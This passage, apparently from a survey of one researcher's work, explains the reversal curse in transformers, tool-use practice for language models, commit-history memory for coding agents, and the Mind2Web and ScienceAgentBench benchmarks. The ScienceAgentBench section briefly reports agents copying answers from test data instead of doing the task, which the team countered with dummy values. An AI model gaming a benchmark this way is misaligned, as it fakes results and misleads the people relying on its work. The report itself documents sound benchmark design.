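Then they gave every entity a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, and made ten entities share each part. Accuracy, which counts only first guesses, fell to 0.0%, whatever the model's depth. With the same number of entities and no names, the models scored about 0.95 on a different measure. That score is possible only if at least 90% of first guesses were right, so the change of measure can't explain the drop.

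Wang and Sun argue that the cause is a version of the binding problem, a long-standing question in neuroscience about how a brain or network joins scattered information into a single concept. They suggest two ways transformers fail to do this.

The first problem is inconsistency. When the model reads "Mary Stone", its lower layers form a representation of her. When it predicts "Mary Stone" as an answer, its upper layers form another. Nothing in the design makes these two the same, so what the model learns about her as an answer doesn't carry over to her as a subject.

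The second is entanglement, which happens during learning. Say that $a$ and $b$ are the model's representations of Mary Stone and Mary Reed. The network computes both from the same weight matrix $V$, as $a = V\alpha$ and $b = V\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the patterns of activity that the two names produce in the layer before. Training can't adjust $a$ directly. It can only adjust $V$, and one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the error $L$ changes $a$ by

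$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} \;-\; \eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}.$$

The first term moves Mary Stone's representation in the direction that reduces the model's error on her. The second moves it in the direction that Mary Reed's representation needed to go. The size of the second term depends on $\alpha^{\top}\beta$, the overlap between the two names' activation patterns. If the names activated no units in common, the overlap would be zero and the second term would vanish. Similar names share units, so training the model on one woman disturbs its representation of the other. The formula covers a single layer and treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, but Wang and Sun expect the disturbance to build up over many layers.

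### Two repairs and an arithmetic test

Wang and Sun addressed inconsistency with the joint-embedding predictive architecture, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The lower layers turn each name into a vector, and the rest of the network predicts the missing entity's vector instead of the words of its name. Training favours predictions that are closer to the right entity's vector than to those of other entities in the same batch. The same lower layers produce the target vector, so an entity has the same representation whether it is an input or the prediction target.

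This worked, best of all in shallow models. The score was 0.864 with one layer for reading names and one for prediction, but only 0.230 with three layers for reading names and eighteen for prediction. Deeper models' scores could also fall to near zero when 20 entities, instead of ten, shared each part of a name. Entanglement would produce both results.

To reduce entanglement, they replaced part of the name-reading module with a memory layer, a very wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. In this experiment, the memory layer in effect gave each name its own embedding again, which removed the overlap. Scores rose sharply. Widening the ordinary layers to almost as many parameters helped much less, so the gain didn't come from extra capacity. Adding a memory layer to a standard transformer did not improve reversal, because the inconsistency remained.

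Reversal also matters for arithmetic. Given "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", a model can retrieve 5 and 3 and add them to get 8. To store the result, it has to go from "8 is the value of Z" to "Z equals 8", which is a reversal. It can then use Z to work out other values, building up a chain of deductions as it learns. Wang and Sun tested this on problems with between 400 and 6,500 facts, where the unknown quantity was three steps from any known value. Standard transformers failed, but Wang and Sun's model, with both repairs, outperformed OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its lead grew with the size of the problem.

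There were only 20 problems of each size, and as in the search task, one side had been trained on the facts while the other was only given them in a prompt. Gemini did the sums correctly, but in seven of the ten errors that Wang and Sun examined, it had guessed without checking its guess thoroughly against the other facts.

They acknowledge that both repairs "rely heavily on human scaffolding". The joint-embedding design works because they knew where in the network each entity's representation would form. The memory layer works because every name in their data belonged to exactly one entity, and the layer would hinder the model if one entity had two names. They present the designs as support for their diagnosis and leave open how a model could learn such binding on its own.

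### Can training data fix reversal?

Other researchers had reduced the reversal curse by changing the training, for example by hiding parts of a sentence so that the model has to predict the subject as well as the object. Wang and Sun say that such methods work around the problem, because the model still doesn't store the two directions as one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) supports this view. In models trained with hidden words, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, which suggests that the models store them separately.

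Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got further without reversed facts or a new architecture. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on statements such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob", along with statements that are true by definition, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model then correctly answered about half of the questions like "The wife of Bob is?", compared with almost none before. Adding the simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so the method seems to depend on practice with the word "wife" in front of the right answer.

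Ma and colleagues count Wang and Sun among those who see the reversal curse as a fundamental failure of this kind of language model. That is only partly fair, because Wang and Sun's first experiment showed that ordinary transformers could learn reversal when names were removed. Ma's own results are consistent with this. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a single token, which has its own embedding, and about 10% when names were three tokens long.

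## What has Wang contributed to tool use and software agents?

The transformers in Wang's reasoning experiments had to answer from parametric memory alone. Wang also led two papers on helping agents use tools to look things up and take actions. In one, models practise with each tool in advance. The other gives a coding agent a searchable record of a project's history. Wang had a smaller part in two large benchmark projects at Ohio State, Mind2Web and ScienceAgentBench.

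### Practising with a tool

By 2024 researchers had connected language models to as many as 16,000 tools, and most of their work aimed to add more tools or make them easier to add. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) studied how accurately a model uses the tools it already has, which is important if a tool makes payments, for example. The work came out of Wang's internship at Semantic Machines, according to a footnote, and all four co-authors list that Microsoft team as their affiliation.

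The tools were 50 APIs, services that a program calls by sending a message in a fixed format. They included Google search, Wikipedia, weather forecasts and football statistics. A call counted as correct if it named the right tool and filled in the right details, such as the city. GPT-4 made the correct call for only 60.8% of the test requests. ToolLLaMA-v2, an open model that other researchers had trained on 126,000 examples of tool use, did so for 37.3%.

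The proposed remedy is simulated trial and error, in which a model practises with a tool before any user needs it. With the weather-forecast tool, the loop runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT reads the tool's description and makes up a plausible request, such as "Will it rain in Seattle tomorrow?"
2. It writes a short note on what to do next, calls the tool and reads the result. If the call fails, it can use the error message to correct itself, up to a limit of four calls.
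3. It answers the request and states whether it succeeded.
4. It makes up another request and starts again.

The model uses two kinds of memory to keep its practice useful. Short-term memory holds the full record of the last few attempts, including errors and everything the tool returned, and is cleared after every four attempts. If the forecast for Seattle also contains the UV index, for example, the model can ask about that next. Long-term memory lists all past requests for the tool and whether each one succeeded, and the model is told to try something different. It makes a total of 60 attempts with each tool.

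Without short-term memory, ChatGPT mostly asked what the weather would be like, often on a named day such as Friday. The tool didn't accept days of the week, but the model kept trying them, and the share of usable examples fell from 78.3% to 51.7%. Without long-term memory, ten of its 60 requests were for New York's weather over the next five days, in nearly the same words. With both memories, its requests were all different and covered 16 kinds of information, from humidity to sunset times.

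GPT-4 then removed the bad examples and ChatGPT reworded the rest, which left about 140 per tool. A model can either receive the eight examples most similar to each new request in its prompt or learn from all of them through fine-tuning, which is further training of its weights. The table gives the share of correct calls.

| Model | No practice examples | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned on examples |
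|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 10.7% | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 32.7% | 62.9% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 30.1% | 47.9% | 76.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.5% | 75.6% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 76.3% | not tested |

After fine-tuning, the small Mistral model beat unaided GPT-4 by 16 points and roughly matched GPT-4 with examples. Feedback from the tools mattered most. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the practice sessions, the fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat-7B's score fell from 73.3% to 50.5%.

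The comparison probably makes the practised models look better than they are. The test requests came from the same practice sessions as the training examples, and some of GPT-4's errors were not clearly errors. When asked for the main causes of climate change, it searched Google, but the answer key listed Wikipedia. About 11 of the 30 errors the researchers examined were similarly ambiguous. If all such answers were acceptable, GPT-4's unaided score would be about 75%. Practice examples in the prompt removed more than half of these ambiguous errors, so part of the gain probably comes from learning which tool is marked correct.

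Practice also can't teach a model every fact a tool requires. Nearly half of the fine-tuned Mistral model's notable errors came from gaps in its general knowledge. For example, the correct code for looking up Union City station was UCTY, but the model used UNION.

### Adding tools without losing old ones

Fine-tuning a model on new tools can erase its ability to use earlier ones. To measure this, Wang and colleagues split a set of tools into four batches and trained a Llama model on one batch after another. It scored 80.6% on the first batch right after training on it, 1.7% after training on the second, and zero after the third.

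Replaying old examples prevented most of the loss. In each round, the researchers mixed in 10% of the examples for every earlier tool, along with 2,000 general instructions to protect the model's other abilities. After four rounds, the model scored 72.8% across all the tools, compared with 34.7% without replay and 74.1% for a model trained on all the tools at once. Its scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed. Its score on the first batch of tools still fell to 65.0%, so a longer series of updates might need more replay.

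Each practice request needed only one tool call, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks that chain several tools together. Wang and colleagues also point out that examples of successful calls can't easily teach a model when *not* to use a tool. They didn't check whether users would have got the right answer, because the correct answer to a question about tomorrow's weather, for example, changes every day.

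### Giving a coding agent a project's history

Wang's second paper is about code localization, which means finding the files that a fix must change. Its method stores experience as text that an agent can search, without changing the model's weights. Five of the six co-authors are at Microsoft, and the sixth is Huan Sun.

The starting point was LocAgent, a 2025 system that maps a project's code as a network of files, classes and functions. A language model searches this network, follows its links and reads the code it finds. But the model starts work on each bug with no prior information about the project, whereas an experienced developer remembers similar bugs and what the main files do.

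Wang and colleagues give an example from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Django can generate small programs that update a database, and one of these was missing a line it needed. LocAgent found some of the relevant code but stopped before reaching the file with the bug. A simple search of Django's history for "migration" and "import" would have found several related fixes.

The researchers added two stores of information to LocAgent:

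- **Episodic memory** contains the project's last 7,000 commits, the saved changes that make up its history. The agent searches the short messages that developers wrote for them, then opens any commit that looks relevant to see the changed code and the original bug report.
- **Semantic memory** contains summaries of the 200 files that developers edit most often, since frequently changed files are more likely to contain bugs. A language model writes the summaries in advance, at about 23 cents each. In Django, these 200 files included 83.1% of the files that needed fixing.

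To avoid leaking the answer, the researchers used only commits from before each bug report and removed past reports whose text overlapped with it. Keyword search worked better than searching by similarity of meaning, perhaps because parts of a program can have similar names but do different jobs.

They tested the system on 500 bugs from SWE-bench-verified, which covers 12 projects, and 130 from SWE-bench-live, which covers 62. The main measure, Acc@5, is the share of bugs for which the agent's top five files include every file that needs changing. Acc@1 is the same measure using only the top file. All the runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

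| System | Verified, Acc@1 | Verified, Acc@5 | Live, Acc@1 | Live, Acc@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocAgent | 64.8% | 71.6% | 59.2% | 63.1% |
| With episodic memory | 67.8% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| With semantic memory | 65.0% | 72.8% | 56.9% | 63.9% |
| With both | 68.6% | 76.5% | 60.8% | 66.2% |

The two memories worked best together, and past commits helped more than file summaries. Summaries alone slightly lowered Acc@1 on the live benchmark. The gains on that benchmark are small, since the 3.1-point gain in Acc@5 amounts to four bugs. On the verified set, better localization led to more repairs. When a separate program wrote fixes for the files each agent had found, the share of bugs it resolved rose from 37.0% to 40.4%.

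Access to a short commit history could make the agent perform worse. In the five projects with fewer than 10,000 commits, Acc@5 fell from 67.4% to 54.3%, a drop of six bugs out of 46. Wang and colleagues think that searches of a short history return mostly irrelevant commits, which distract the model. They suggest training agents to judge when to consult memory.

They also describe a clear correlation between the length of a project's history and the benefit of memory, but their figures look more like a threshold effect. Among the seven projects with longer histories, the two with the fewest commits, pytest and Sphinx, gained the most. That makes sense if the agent sees only the latest 7,000 commits, because a project with 40,000 commits would then have no advantage over one with 12,000.

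It is unknown whether a stronger model would benefit as much. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, fixed 72% of the bugs in a smaller version of SWE-bench-verified. Such an agent may need less help finding the right file, but it too starts with no memory of the project unless someone supplies it.

### Two team benchmarks

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on ordinary websites, such as booking a flight. Paid workers demonstrated each of its 2,350 tasks, which cover 137 sites. At each step, the agent sees a saved copy of the page and has to choose the next click or entry. The best model got 52.0% of steps right on sites it had trained on and under 40% on unfamiliar ones. No model completed more than 7.1% of whole tasks, since a single wrong step meant failure. All eight authors,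 including Wang, helped check the demonstrations.

On saved pages, an agent fails if it takes a different but equally good route. A successor, Online-Mind2Web, avoids this by running 300 tasks on live sites and having a language model judge the results, as *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) describes. Scores in 2026 vary widely. *BrowserForge* (2026) reports 38.0% for a small open model that its team trained, and *Avenir-Web* (2026) reports 53.7% for an open-source agent running Gemini 3 Pro. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard lists developers' own figures of 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 97.0% for an agent from the company Browser Use. Different judges produced those last two scores, so their ranking is uncertain, but the best agents now seem to complete most of the tasks.

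*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents can do the data analysis behind published research, using 102 tasks from 44 papers in bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology. In one task, the agent must write a program that maps gaps in the coverage of Toronto's fire stations. The paper's contribution note lists Wang among nine students who collected the tasks, verified them and rated the agents' programs. In early trials, some agents copied the answers from the test data instead of training a model to predict them, so the team replaced those answers with dummy values. With three attempts per task, the best standard agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 34.3%. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 42.2%, at more than ten times the cost. Chen and colleagues concluded that claims of fully automated research were premature.

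Scores for current models on ScienceAgentBench are hard to find. Princeton University has paused updates to its leaderboard, where OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, leads with 33.3%. That score comes from a single run, according to the leaderboard's *ScienceAgentBench* page, so it isn't comparable with the original best-of-three scores. Newer tests suggest that agents have improved a great deal since then. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 solved 67.1% of 85 hard scientific coding tasks. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) sets longer research campaigns. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72% of its trials there, but the ten agents tested passed only 51 of 180 trials in total.
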